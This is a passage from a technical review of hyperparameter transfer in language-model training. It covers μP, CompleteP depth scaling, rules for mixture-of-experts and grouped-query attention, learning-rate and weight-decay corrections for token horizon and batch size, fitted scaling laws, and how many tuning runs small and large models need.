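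Many model families grow by adding attention heads of a fixed size. The target would then have 64 heads with d still at 64, and the attention multiplier would stay at 0.125.

### Checking the implementation

These rules are easy to get wrong, and the mistakes are hard to see at the base width, where every factor equals 1. A missing 1/m has no effect on the small model but can spoil the large one. Yang and colleagues propose a *coordinate check* to find such errors. A researcher builds the network at several widths, trains each version for a few steps, and records how far the entries of each layer's output have moved from their starting values. For every layer, a plot of the typical movement against width should be flat. A rising line suggests that a learning rate or an initial weight is too large, while a line falling towards zero suggests that the layer would barely learn in a wide network.

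In their example, they trained Transformers for four Adam steps. Under standard parametrization, the logits and attention scores changed more in wider networks after a single step, while the change in the embeddings did not depend on width. Under μP, none of the three changes depended on width. The check takes almost no compute because it needs only a few steps at each width.

The training loss is another way to test the code. Under μP, with the same base settings, a wider network should do at least as well as a narrower one at every point in training. Yang and colleagues found this in four-layer Transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768, except for a brief stretch around 100 million tokens, which they attribute to noise because they ran only one seed. If a wider model falls behind early in a run, the code probably contains an error.

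### The first large tests

In the original experiments, Yang and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on small proxy models and copied them to targets up to 168 times larger. The targets were two translation models, the language model BERT-large, and a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. For the translation models, the table gives a median BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, so higher is better. For the other two, it gives a loss.

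| Target | Proxy | Compute for tuning | Result with transfer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 40 million parameters | 4 million | Equal to trying 5 settings on the target | 35.33 | 35.00 with direct tuning |
| Translation, 211 million | 15 million | Equal to trying 3 settings on the target | 26.34 | 26.40 with the default settings |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | About one BERT-large run | 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
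| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 7% of the target run | 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

The smallest test gives the clearest evidence because the team repeated the whole search 25 times. They could test 64 settings on the proxy with the compute needed for 5 on the full model. Transfer improved the median score only slightly but was much more reliable, with a lower-quartile score of 35.27, compared with 33.62 for searching on the full model. When they copied settings from a proxy under standard parametrization, training diverged in both translation tests and for BERT.

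"Tensor Programs V" tuned GPT-3 using a small proxy that kept all 32 layers but shrank the width from 4,096 to 256. The search trained this proxy 467 times with random hyperparameters, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion, and about a fifth of the runs diverged. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with hyperparameters from the search performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

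This result is weaker evidence for μP than it looks. The team later found that their retrained baseline encoded token positions differently from the new model. They had also trained the new model in 32-bit arithmetic, because it repeatedly diverged in 16-bit, while the baseline used 16-bit. Either difference could explain part of the 0.05-nat gap. Nobody searched for the best settings at full size, so the experiment shows that the transferred settings were good but not how close they were to the best. The proxies also trained on far fewer tokens than the target's 300 billion, and μP's theory does not cover transfer across token counts.

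Developers have nonetheless adopted the method, using it to train models with at least 13 billion parameters, according to *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

*Tensor Programs V* found that Transformers generally needed at least a width of 256, four layers and 5,000 training steps for their hyperparameters to transfer to larger models. Very narrow networks behave too differently from wide ones, partly because sums of only a few random terms are noisy. Initializing the output and query weights at zero reduces this mismatch by removing a random signal that is strong only in narrow networks. Keeping the dimension of each attention head at 32 or more, even when the rest of the model shrinks, also reduces it.

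A proxy is useful only if its best learning rate already matches the large model's while its loss is still clearly worse. If the proxy's loss were as good, there would be no reason to train the large model. Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that such a range of widths exists, but they had no theory to explain why the best learning rate stabilizes at much smaller widths than the loss does.

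### Making networks deeper

The rules for width cover only part of what changes on a ladder like Beam's, where depth grows at the same rate as width. Each layer of a Transformer contains residual blocks, which add their output to a running total instead of replacing it. A deeper network makes more of these additions. Extensions of μP to depth therefore shrink each contribution:

h_new = h + m_L^(−α)·F(h),

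where h is the running total, F(h) is the block's output, m_L is the depth divided by the base model's depth, and α is a constant between 0.5 and 1. At the start of training the contributions are random and add up roughly as the square root of their number, so an α of 0.5 is enough to keep the total stable. A method called depth-μP uses this value. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for an α of 1, which scales each residual branch by 1/depth, and call the resulting set of rules CompleteP.

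Their argument concerns how each block learns. Take a block that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, W_1 and then W_2, in a network of L layers. If the L updates together are to change the total by a constant amount, each weight must move by an amount proportional to L^(α−1). The change in the block's output then has two parts:

- a linear part, in which one weight moves and the other stays put, proportional to L^(−α)·L^(α−1) = L^(−1);
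- a nonlinear part, the product of both movements, proportional to L^(−α)·L^(2(α−1)) = L^(α−2).

The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is proportional to L^(α−1). With α = 1, the ratio is the same at every depth. With α = 0.5, it falls as 1/√L, so in a network 64 times deeper, each block's ratio is an eighth as large. Theorists call a block that learns almost linearly *lazy*. If a deep target is lazy and its shallow proxy is not, the proxy would be a poor guide, because its best settings depend partly on nonlinear effects that are weaker in the target. CompleteP, which uses α = 1, is also convenient because L^(α−1) equals 1, so the learning rate needs no correction for depth.

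To test this, Dey and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and initial weight size changed with depth under standard parametrization, under μP and with α at 0.5, but not under CompleteP. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the choice of learning rate mattered less, but CompleteP still reached the lowest loss at every depth without further tuning.

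In models with about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP reached the μP model's loss with 11.8 percent less compute at the best shape, which had 32 layers, and with 34.4 percent less at 179 layers. Models with α = 0.5 did worse than plain μP at both depths.

Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, dispute part of this. In their experiments the learning rate transferred across depth with α at either 0.5 or 1, and their largest model did slightly better at 0.5. Their network normalizes queries and keys, which makes training more stable, but transfer still worked when they removed the normalization.

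They suspect that the disagreement may come from ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gradients shrink as a network gets wider. If ε does not shrink with them, it eventually dominates the denominator and the updates become too small. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that CompleteP's original rule for ε in the embedding layer was wrong, and that the error was enough to make their network fail a thorough coordinate check. The published code also used one value of ε for all weights, against the paper's advice. Dey and colleagues have since corrected both their table and their code. Whether α should be 0.5 or 1 remains unsettled, but both groups agree that depth needs its own rule.

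That matters for research on model shape as well as for tuning. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a width of about 100 times the depth was best, close to the ratio Reflection AI uses for Beam, but they used standard parametrization, which puts deep networks at a disadvantage. With CompleteP, Dey and colleagues found a best width-to-depth ratio of about 60 or less for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The best ratio rose with model size, so 100 may still be reasonable for a model as large as Beam. Deeper shapes also came closer to the best loss with CompleteP. A ratio as low as 11.8 was within 1 percent of it, compared with 38.7 under μP. Dey and colleagues argue that the *Gemstones* experiments also put deep networks at a disadvantage, because their learning-rate rule for depth was incomplete. If they are right, McLeish and colleagues underestimated the advantage of deep models per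 FLOP.

### Mixture-of-experts layers and grouped-query attention

Large models now often contain layers that the original rules did not cover, such as mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, a small set of weights called the router selects which subnetworks, or experts, process each token. A team that enlarges such a model can add experts or make each one bigger, and it also has to set a learning rate for the router.

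*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) extends CompleteP to mixture-of-experts layers. The router's learning rate scales as 1/width, like a hidden layer's. The layer averages the outputs of the active experts, so the learning rate doesn't need to change when experts are added. If the ratio of the experts' inner width to the model's width grows by some factor, the learning rate and initial weight scale of each expert's second matrix are divided by that factor.

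These rules hold only while the share of experts active for each token stays constant. If one expert in four is active, each expert trains on about a quarter of the tokens, while the router and attention layers train on all of them. Changing the share changes how much data each expert receives, which changes the best settings. A model with 1 of 4 experts active should therefore scale up to one with 8 of 32 active, rather than 1 of 32.

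Jiang and colleagues tuned a mixture-of-experts base model with 38 million active parameters and varied the width, depth, number of experts and expert size one at a time. The best learning rate and initial weight size held across models from 51 million to 2 billion total parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Training was more sensitive to the constant multipliers that the theory leaves free than it is in ordinary Transformers, and poorly chosen multipliers could make it unstable. The base model of a mixture-of-experts ladder may therefore need more careful tuning.

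Grouped-query attention saves memory when a model generates text. Several query heads share one set of keys and values. If r query heads share each set, the matrices that produce the keys and values have n inputs but only n/r outputs.

Chickering and colleagues derive the learning rate for these matrices from the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The initial matrix, with entries of typical size 1/√n, has a norm of about 1 + 1/√r. An Adam step that moves every entry by η has a norm of about η·n/√r. To keep the ratio of these norms constant, η must be proportional to (1 + √r)/n. Dividing by 2 matches the ordinary rule when r is 1, so the multiplier on the usual hidden learning rate is (1 + √r)/2. When r is 8, the multiplier is 1.91, and the rate of 0.0005 from the worked transfer becomes 0.00096 for keys and values.

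Their paper also shows that the coordinate check can miss errors. Ordinary μP passes the check on a network with grouped-query attention, but its learning rate fails to transfer when r changes. A layer's output changes both because its own weights change and because its inputs do. If the updates to its weights are too small, changes from earlier layers can still keep the total change in its output constant across widths. Chickering and colleagues found the error by measuring the spectral norms of the weight matrices.

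Even with the corrected rule, transfer between different values of r was noisy, and they advise caution. Using the same r at every rung of a ladder can avoid the issue, because the factor is then constant.

### Separate settings for each part of the network

μP already gives different learning rates to embeddings and hidden weights once a model is wider than its base. At the base width itself, researchers usually give every part the same rate, for no better reason than convenience. Mlodozeniec and colleagues asked how much a team could gain by tuning each part separately, and whether the gain would survive transfer.

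They divided a Transformer into 13 types of module, such as the embeddings and the matrices of the feed-forward layers. For each type they tuned the learning rate, weight decay, initial weight size and three other optimizer settings. They also tuned the strength of the residual branches by depth, which brought the total to 79 numbers. Random search worked badly because the modules interact and the learning rate at which training breaks down differs between them by several orders of magnitude. They therefore searched near the best settings found so far and narrowed the search whenever progress stalled.

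The search used up to 5,000 runs of a 50-million-parameter model on 1.6 billion tokens and took 6,730 GPU hours. It achieved 99 percent of the improvement in less than half that time. At this size, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match one with separate settings.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues then transferred both sets of hyperparameters to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which took over 400 times the compute. Separate settings still helped, but the speed-up fell to about 1.3 times, which fits the pattern of proxy-scale bias. They don't know whether separate settings matter less in large models or whether the transfer was imperfect.

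Transfer is likely to be somewhat imperfect at that size. Using the best shared learning rate from a model with 58 million parameters to train one with 483 million made the larger model's loss slightly worse than it could have been. Starting from a model with at least 136 million parameters removed almost all of this penalty.

### Transfer on a ladder

Each rung of the example ladder has twice as many parameters as the one before, so with a fixed shape its width and depth are each 1.26 times as large. Relative to the smallest rung, the rules give hidden learning rates of 1, 0.79, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.40 for the rungs and 0.25 for the target. Under CompleteP, the multipliers on the residual branches follow the same sequence. The learning rates also need a correction for the larger rungs' longer token horizons, which the rules for width and depth do not provide.

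If the team instead chose a learning rate on the smallest rung and used it on every rung, it would be 2.5 times too high for the hidden layers on the largest. A candidate could then seem to gain on the baseline as models grew only because it tolerated high learning rates better, and the team could mistake this for a better slope. When both methods are close to their own optimum at every rung, a difference between their curves is more likely to come from the methods themselves.

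Transfer also lets researchers compare designs that would otherwise each need a new hyperparameter search at every size. Jiang and colleagues used their rules to compare models that had the same number of parameters but either many small experts or a few large ones, without retuning any of the models. Many small experts did better, as earlier studies had also found.

The base settings still have to suit the method under test. μP transfers settings between different sizes of one recipe, and Yang and colleagues warn that settings tuned on one dataset or task may not suit another. A candidate that changes the data, the optimizer or the architecture needs its own search, or it will be badly tuned on every rung, as the rival was. The team can run that search at one size, and trying ten learning rates on the smallest rung takes 0.26 percent of the target run's compute.

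## Where hyperparameter transfer fails, and fitted rules as an alternative

The rules of μP and CompleteP cover width and depth, but a ladder with constant tokens per parameter also lengthens the token horizon. From the smallest rung of the example ladder to a target the size of Beam, the parameter count and the token horizon both grow 62-fold. The batch size usually grows too, because a larger batch keeps more processors busy at once.

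A learning-rate sweep shows whether a transfer rule still works for a wider model, a longer run or a larger batch. A researcher trains one model at several learning rates and plots the final loss against the logarithm of the rate, which gives a U-shaped curve. The researcher then makes the change, repeats the sweep and divides each learning rate by the factor the rule prescribes. The lowest points of the curves should now line up, and a shift to one side means the rule has failed.

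Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, trained more than 250 models in sweeps of this kind. For a model with 350 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the best learning rate was about 0.00058. At roughly half that rate the loss was 0.006 higher, and at a quarter of it 0.027 higher. Using the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, those increases correspond to about 4 percent and 20 percent of the compute. Either is tolerable in a target run, but a ladder is used to detect differences between methods that are often no larger.

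### Longer training runs

A high learning rate makes fast progress but keeps the weights jittering around a good solution. A longer run has time to make the same progress in smaller steps, so its best rate is lower. Bjorck and colleagues measured this effect in models of 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a fixed batch of about half a million tokens. For their smallest model, the best rate fell about sevenfold as the run grew 16-fold, from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.00061 at 100 billion and 0.00021 at 400 billion.

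They repeated part of this experiment under μP, whose theory doesn't cover changes in the token horizon. The best learning rate in the sweep still fell as the horizon grew.

For each model size, the best rate was close to a power law in the token horizon. Bjorck and colleagues then fitted one formula to their three largest models, which had 760 million to 2.7 billion parameters:

best learning rate = 0.00155·N^(−0.23)·D^(−0.32),

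where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, both in billions. Ten times the tokens cuts the best rate to 0.48 of its value, since 10^(−0.32) = 0.48. From the smallest rung of the example ladder to the target, the token horizon alone cuts it to 0.27. A team that adjusted only for width and depth would therefore train the target at nearly four times the right rate.

The exponent is larger for small models. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for the four models with at least 350 million parameters, but 0.65 at 125 million and 0.70 at 50 million. A learning-rate correction fitted to small models would therefore be biased when applied to larger ones. A team that measured the exponent on a 50-million-parameter model and applied it over a 62-fold increase in tokens would set the target model's learning rate about five times too low.

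Extrapolation worked fairly well within one model size. Bjorck and colleagues fitted the power law for the 50-million-parameter model on horizons up to 100 billion tokens, and its predictions up to 800 billion were within about 15 percent of the measured optimal learning rate. Keeping the rate from 100 billion tokens would have given an error of more than 250 percent. The same test was less accurate for the 125-million-parameter model, where the predicted rate was a third too high at 400 billion tokens.

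Bjorck and colleagues also applied the method to the architecture of Llama-1, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on a trillion tokens. Sweeps at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens gave an exponent of 0.3 and a predicted best learning rate of 0.000115 for the full run. Meta had used 0.0003, about 2.6 times as much. They estimated that the higher rate increased the loss by at most 0.027. The penalty is small because the U-shaped curves flatten as runs get longer. Nobody retrained the model at the lower rate to check the estimate.

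Bjorck and colleagues trained their smallest model for one, two and four passes over a fixed pool of 25 billion tokens. The best learning rate fell as the number of passes grew, just as it had with more fresh text. If a ladder repeats data to match the target run, each rung's learning rate should therefore depend on the total number of tokens it trains on, including repeats.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that the best learning rate needs adjusting for a longer run, but by a different amount. With the batch size held constant, the best rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training steps. Ten times the tokens would then cut it to 0.32 of its value, rather than to 0.48 as under the earlier study's rule. They consider this compatible with the range of exponents in that study. The two rules differ by only 50 percent over a tenfold increase in tokens, but by a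 factor of two over the 62-fold increase on the example ladder.

The learning-rate schedule complicates any such rule. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules in which the rate could only stay level or step down, and looked for the best one at each of five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run. A rule that adjusts only the peak rate therefore captures only part of what should change with training length. They also tested their square-root rule only with a cosine-shaped decay, so it may not hold for other schedules.

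### Larger batches and deeper networks

The usual correction for batch size is also a square root, which comes from how gradient noise adds up over steps. The gradient from one batch is the sum of a signal that is the same for every batch and noise that depends on the tokens in that batch. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so when noise dominates, each step has a size of about η and a mostly random direction. Over k steps, these movements add up to about η·√k.

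If the batch is κ times larger and the total number of tokens stays the same, the run has k/κ steps, so the learning rate must rise to √κ·η to keep the random movement the same. This learning rate also keeps the total movement along the signal unchanged. Averaging over the larger batch reduces the noise by a factor of √κ, so after Adam's division the signal in each step is √κ times larger. Combined with the √κ times higher learning rate, this offsets having κ times fewer steps. Doubling the batch therefore means multiplying the learning rate by 1.41.

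Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by sweeping the learning rate at several batch sizes with three seeds each. The lowest points of the loss curves lined up under the square-root rule and drifted without it. They expect the rule to fail for very large batches, because the approximation behind it holds only when steps are small enough and batches are noisy enough.

Combining the corrections for batch size and token horizon gives a learning rate proportional to √(batch size/token horizon). If a team lengthens a run only by enlarging the batch, keeping the number of steps fixed, the two corrections cancel and the learning rate can stay the same. Sweeps by Mlodozeniec and colleagues confirmed this almost exactly. The right token correction on a ladder therefore depends on how the batch size changes between rungs. A team that took an exponent from a fixed-batch study and applied it to rungs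 whose batches grow with the horizon would lower its learning rates too much.

In one small check, batch size and training horizon affected the best learning rate separately. Bjorck and colleagues doubled the batch size for their 1.3-billion-parameter model and ran sweeps at 25 and 50 billion tokens. The best learning rate was higher at both horizons, but it fell with the horizon at about the same pace as with the original batch size.

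As an alternative to CompleteP, Bjorck and colleagues suggest keeping μP for width and multiplying the learning rate by depth to the power −0.23, a fitted exponent. A network four times deeper would then train at 0.73 times the learning rate. The evidence is thin, because the models used to fit the exponent had between 24 and 32 layers and differed mostly in width. Reflection AI handles depth in Beam's architecture by dividing the running total at each sublayer by the square root of the number of contributions so far, which keeps the total's typical size constant at any depth.

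### What weight decay does

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the most common version of AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. Any rule that changes the learning rate therefore also changes how much the weights decay per step, often unintentionally.

*How to Set AdamW's Weight Decay as You Scale Model and Dataset Size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) treats the current weights as a kind of running average of past updates. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, an update made s steps ago has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^s, so recent updates count most and the average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. Wang and Aitchison argue that transfer requires this timescale to be the same for small and large models, so that the final weights of both average over the same stretch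 of training data.

In the earlier transfer from a width of 256 to 4,096, μP cut the hidden learning rate from 0.008 to 0.0005. The table adds a decay coefficient of 0.1 for the small model.

| Network | Learning rate η | Decay coefficient λ | Timescale 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 256 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 1,250 steps |
| Width 4,096, λ unchanged | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 20,000 steps |
| Width 4,096, λ multiplied by 16 | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 1,250 steps |

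In a run of 10,000 steps, the small network averages over about an eighth of the run, while the wide network with the same λ retains its earliest updates throughout. When μP divides the learning rate by some factor, multiplying λ by that factor restores the timescale. Researchers call this *independent* weight decay, because the shrinkage per step no longer depends on how μP scales the learning rate.

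Several groups had found that learning rates transfer well under μP only with independent decay. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, using language models of up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The best base learning rate shifted with width when the decay coefficient was left unchanged, but stayed the same with independent decay. Without weight decay, transfer was in between.

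Kosson and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the theory of μP. They argue that learning depends on the size of an update relative to the weights it changes. After enough steps, the growth from updates and the shrinkage from decay balance, and the relative size settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). Under μP, relative updates should shrink as one over the square root of width, so a network 16 times wider should make relative updates a quarter as large. This happens when λ is unchanged. Independent decay instead makes relative updates equal at all widths, which contradicts the theory but works better.

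Kosson and colleagues explain this by measuring how well updates line up with a layer's inputs. μP's rule for hidden layers assumes that updates line up with the inputs while the weights do not, so an update of a given relative size has more effect in a wider layer. This was true at the start of their runs, but the extra effect in wider layers soon disappeared, for two reasons.

One reason is the batch size. Each update combines contributions from all B tokens in the batch. The resulting change in the output for any one token comes partly from its own contribution, which lines up with it perfectly, and partly from interference by the other tokens. At width n, each interfering term is weaker than the token's own contribution by a factor of √n, but B such terms with random signs add up to about √B times one of them. Interference therefore outweighs the token's own contribution by a factor of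 about √(B/n), which is 23 for their batch of 1,048,576 tokens and width of 2,048. Early in training, the contributions of different tokens point in similar directions, which hides the effect, but they become less correlated as training goes on.

The other reason is that later in training, the weights consist mostly of accumulated updates rather than their random initial values. These accumulated updates line up with the inputs about as well as a new update does, so an update of a given relative size changes the output by about the same relative amount at any width.

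On this account, μP's lower learning rate helps mainly at the beginning. It makes a wide network's first relative updates smaller, and independent decay gradually cancels the reduction, so the two together act like an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing μP's learning-rate scaling and strengthening the warmup. A longer linear warmup, over half the run, did not restore good transfer. An additional warmup that rose exponentially from 1/m of the full rate, where m is the width ratio, could restore it, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

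They also doubt the averaging argument, because each gradient is computed at the weights the network has reached by then, so later updates depend on earlier ones. If training were a weighted average over the data, a single well-chosen step could replace it. Both accounts still recommend keeping ηλ constant as width changes. Kosson and colleagues studied only AdamW in detail, and used a simplified μP that scales learning rates layer by layer but leaves out the special treatment of attention and the output layer. In image classifiers, independent decay again transferred better, but the extra warmup was unnecessary.

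The rules differ for longer runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues scale both the learning rate and λ by the square root of the ratio of batch size to token horizon. At a fixed batch size, training on ten times the tokens therefore cuts the shrinkage per step to a tenth, and the averaging timescale stays the same fraction of the run. In Reflection AI's rule for Beam, the shrinkage scales with tokens to the power −0.64, so it falls only to 0.23 of its previous value. The timescale then grows 4.4-fold in a run ten times longer, which reduces its share of the run by more than half. Both groups report good results at scale, which suggests either that the loss is not very sensitive to the difference or that the right exponent depends on the rest of the recipe.

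### Fitting a law for the best settings

A team can also measure the best learning rate at several small model sizes, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate it to larger models. This requires no theory of what happens inside the network, but it takes sweeps at several sizes, whereas μP needs a sweep at only one.

For Beam, Reflection AI fitted a pair of formulas for the peak learning rate η and the peak weight decay λ, which it applies per step and independently of the learning rate:

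η = C_η·N^(−α_η)·D^(−0.32)·B^0.5

λ = C_λ·N^(−α_λ)·D^(−0.64)·B^1.0

N is the number of active parameters outside the embeddings, D the token horizon and B the batch size. Reflection AI fixed the exponents for D and B and fitted only the two constants C and the two exponents for N, using sweeps on the lower rungs. The exponent of 0.32 for D comes from Bjorck and colleagues, and the 0.5 for B comes from the square-root rule for batches. Both exponents are twice as large for weight decay because the company made λ proportional to η² whenever the batch or the horizon changed.

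A team using this kind of ladder almost has to fix some exponents in advance. With constant tokens per parameter, N and D always grow by the same factor, so sweeps on the rungs can determine only the sum of their exponents. Any split of that sum predicts the same learning rate for a target with the same ratio, so the split matters only if the team later changes the ratio. To separate the exponents, the team needs runs that vary D while holding N fixed. Reflection AI ran such a study and reports that the results agreed with exponents of −0.32 for the learning rate and −0.64 for weight decay.

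The same relation between λ and η let the sweeps use far fewer runs. Beam's optimizer is AdamC, a variant of AdamW that adjusts the decay as the learning rate changes over the run. Once the growth and shrinkage of the weights balance, each step at the peak learning rate changes the weights by about √(2λ) of their size, and their size is proportional to η/√λ. Multiplying η by some factor and λ by its square therefore changes the relative step but not the size of the weights. Reflection AI varied only this factor, over six values from 0.5 to 1.41, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each model size. A full grid over both settings would have taken 36 runs per size instead of six. The company also tried changing the size of the weights separately, which hardly affected the loss.

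For the final run, Reflection AI used a peak learning rate of 0.00076 and a peak decay of 0.00018 per step, which means relative steps of about 1.9 percent. The formula of Bjorck and colleagues, with a square-root correction for Beam's batch of about 50 million tokens, gives a learning rate of only 0.0003. Both values could be right for their own recipes, because Beam has a different optimizer, architecture and weight decay. A team should therefore fit the constant for its own recipe, even if it borrows the exponents.

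Other groups have fitted similar laws. Li and colleagues' Step Law (2025) also gives the best learning rate as a product of powers of model size and data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) fits laws for weight decay and batch size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that it reaches their square-root rule for weight decay from different principles. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, fits a law for mixture-of-experts models trained at a constant learning rate after warmup. The table compares the exponents.

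| Source | Exponent for model size | Exponent for token horizon | Best rate after tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorck and colleagues, 760 million parameters and above | −0.23 | −0.32 | 0.48 |
| Bjorck and colleagues, 50 million parameters | | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | set by transfer rules | −0.50 | 0.32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | −0.22 | −0.35 | 0.45 |

The close match between the first and last rows is encouraging because the two studies used different architectures and schedules. The middle rows, however, are a reason not to treat −0.32 as a universal value.

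### A direct comparison of fitting and transfer

Zhou and colleagues also tested their fitted law against an extended version of μP by using each to set the learning rate for the same two target models. The smaller had 4 billion parameters, 530 million of them active, and the larger had 12 billion, with 1.3 billion active. Both trained on 500 billion tokens.

For the fitted law, they trained models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion total parameters at six or seven learning rates each. These runs stopped at about 120 billion tokens, so the group estimated the loss at 500 billion by fitting a power law plus a constant to each loss curve and extending it. They then used a parabola to find the best learning rate for each combination of model size and horizon, and fitted the law to those optima.

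The shortcut worked well near the optimum. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it predicted a loss of 2.066 at 500 billion tokens, and the actual loss was 2.070. At the lowest learning rate tested, the extended curve fell too steeply because the model had not yet begun to converge. This error makes low learning rates look better than they are.

For transfer, they tuned the learning rate and the size of the initial weights on a proxy with 2 billion total parameters, trained on about 200 billion tokens. They transferred the settings to the smaller target by scaling width alone, and to the larger one by scaling width and depth, with CompleteP's rule for residual branches. They took their correction for the token horizon from Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

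The models with the fitted learning rate scored higher at both sizes on English and Chinese tests of general knowledge given throughout training. The group then trained the two 4-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text while lowering the learning rate. The model with the fitted rate finished with 43.5 percent on the English test and 42.8 percent on the Chinese test, compared with 42.2 and 40.6 percent for the model with the transferred rate.

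Zhou and colleagues suggest that modern architectures have removed the problem μP was meant to solve. In their models, attention scores did not grow with width under standard parametrization, but they did when computed without normalizing the queries and keys. Zhou and colleagues also tuned separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, router and hidden weights, and gained almost nothing over one shared rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did gain from separate settings, but they tuned far more of them.

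The comparison is stronger evidence against this version of transfer than against transfer in general. The token-horizon rule came from experiments with a decaying learning rate, while these models trained at a constant one. Zhou and colleagues also describe keeping weight decay proportional to the learning rate. If they did this when changing the width, they did the opposite of keeping decay independent, which transfer seems to need, and the wide models would have had too little decay. They didn't sweep learning rates on the 12-billion-parameter model, so nobody knows how far either method's learning rate was from the optimum. They also caution that they tested one schedule and one type of architecture and did not look for the scale at which either method stops working.

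The 26 runs used to fit the law took slightly more compute in total than the 12-billion target run, counting only active parameters. Spending that much compute on a fit makes sense for a team that will reuse it for many experiments or for a much larger target, but less sense for a team that often changes its optimizer or architecture.

### Checking the settings from the loss curves

Repeating a sweep on the largest rungs is the most direct test of either method, but it takes the most compute. *Scaling collapse* is a test that uses only the loss curves a ladder already produces.

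It follows from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Suppose each rung trains on r tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal. When a rung has finished a fraction x of its run, its reducible loss is (a + b·(rx)^(−α))·N^(−α). Dividing by the reducible loss at the end of the run gives

(a + b·(rx)^(−α)) / (a + b·r^(−α)).

The model size N cancels out, so with a = b, α = 0.35 and 20 tokens per parameter, every rung should be 7 percent above its final reducible loss halfway through its run. If a researcher rescales each loss curve so that its run length and final reducible loss both equal 1, all the curves should coincide.

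Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that in real training runs with a decaying learning rate, the rescaled loss curves of different model sizes agreed more closely than the curves of one model trained with different seeds. The agreement broke down when the hyperparameters scaled badly with model size. So a rung whose curve departs from the common shape is a good candidate for a new sweep, even if its final loss is close to the fitted line.

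The test requires the same tokens per parameter and the same schedule shape on every rung, and an estimate of the irreducible loss. It detects only settings that go wrong as models grow. If a candidate's learning rate is too low by the same factor on every rung, its curves may still collapse, and only a sweep would find the error.

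## How much tuning each model size needs

A sweep doesn't show that a rung is well tuned unless it tries settings close to the best ones. Small models need many more attempts than large ones to find such settings. Lourie and colleagues measured how many attempts are needed by training Llama-style language models with randomly drawn hyperparameters. They varied seven: the learning rate (from 0.00001 to 0.1), batch size, weight decay, warmup length, two settings of the AdamW optimizer and one setting that affects how the model encodes token positions.

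The models came in seven sizes, doubling from 4 million to 268 million parameters, and each trained on 32 tokens per parameter. The group fitted scaling laws to the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, which had 826 to 934 runs each. They compared fitting methods on the 67 and 134 million parameter models and kept the largest size for a final test.

They then repeated the fit with fewer runs. With 4 random settings per size, the best losses showed no scaling law, and with 16 they were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The law fitted to all the runs had a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character at 268 million parameters.

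Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable scaling law. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared error on the largest models by 98 percent, but the law was recognizable without it. But Porian and colleagues found that including the final layer in the parameter count changed their result considerably. They were estimating how the best model size grows with compute, which is much harder to determine than the loss.

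### Why small models take more runs

At 134 million parameters, 28.1 percent of random hyperparameter settings come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so trying four gives a 73 percent chance of finding at least one of them. At 4 million parameters, the share is 7.9 percent, so it takes 16 settings to get the same chance.

The difference between small and large models grows when a team wants to get closer to the optimum. Near the best settings, the loss surface resembles a bowl that is steep in a few directions and almost flat in the others. The number of steep directions, γ, is the *effective number of hyperparameters*. The share of settings whose loss is within a gap g of the best is proportional to g^(γ/2). Lourie and colleagues estimate that γ is about 2 in their smallest models and falls to 1 as models grow. Halving g therefore leaves 50 percent of the acceptable settings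 for a small model and 71 percent for a large one.

The best of M runs with random settings typically falls within the top 1/M of all settings, so its gap to the optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of effective hyperparameters. In an example from the paper's appendix, reaching a given accuracy takes about 14 runs with one effective hyperparameter, 100 with two, and 858 with three.

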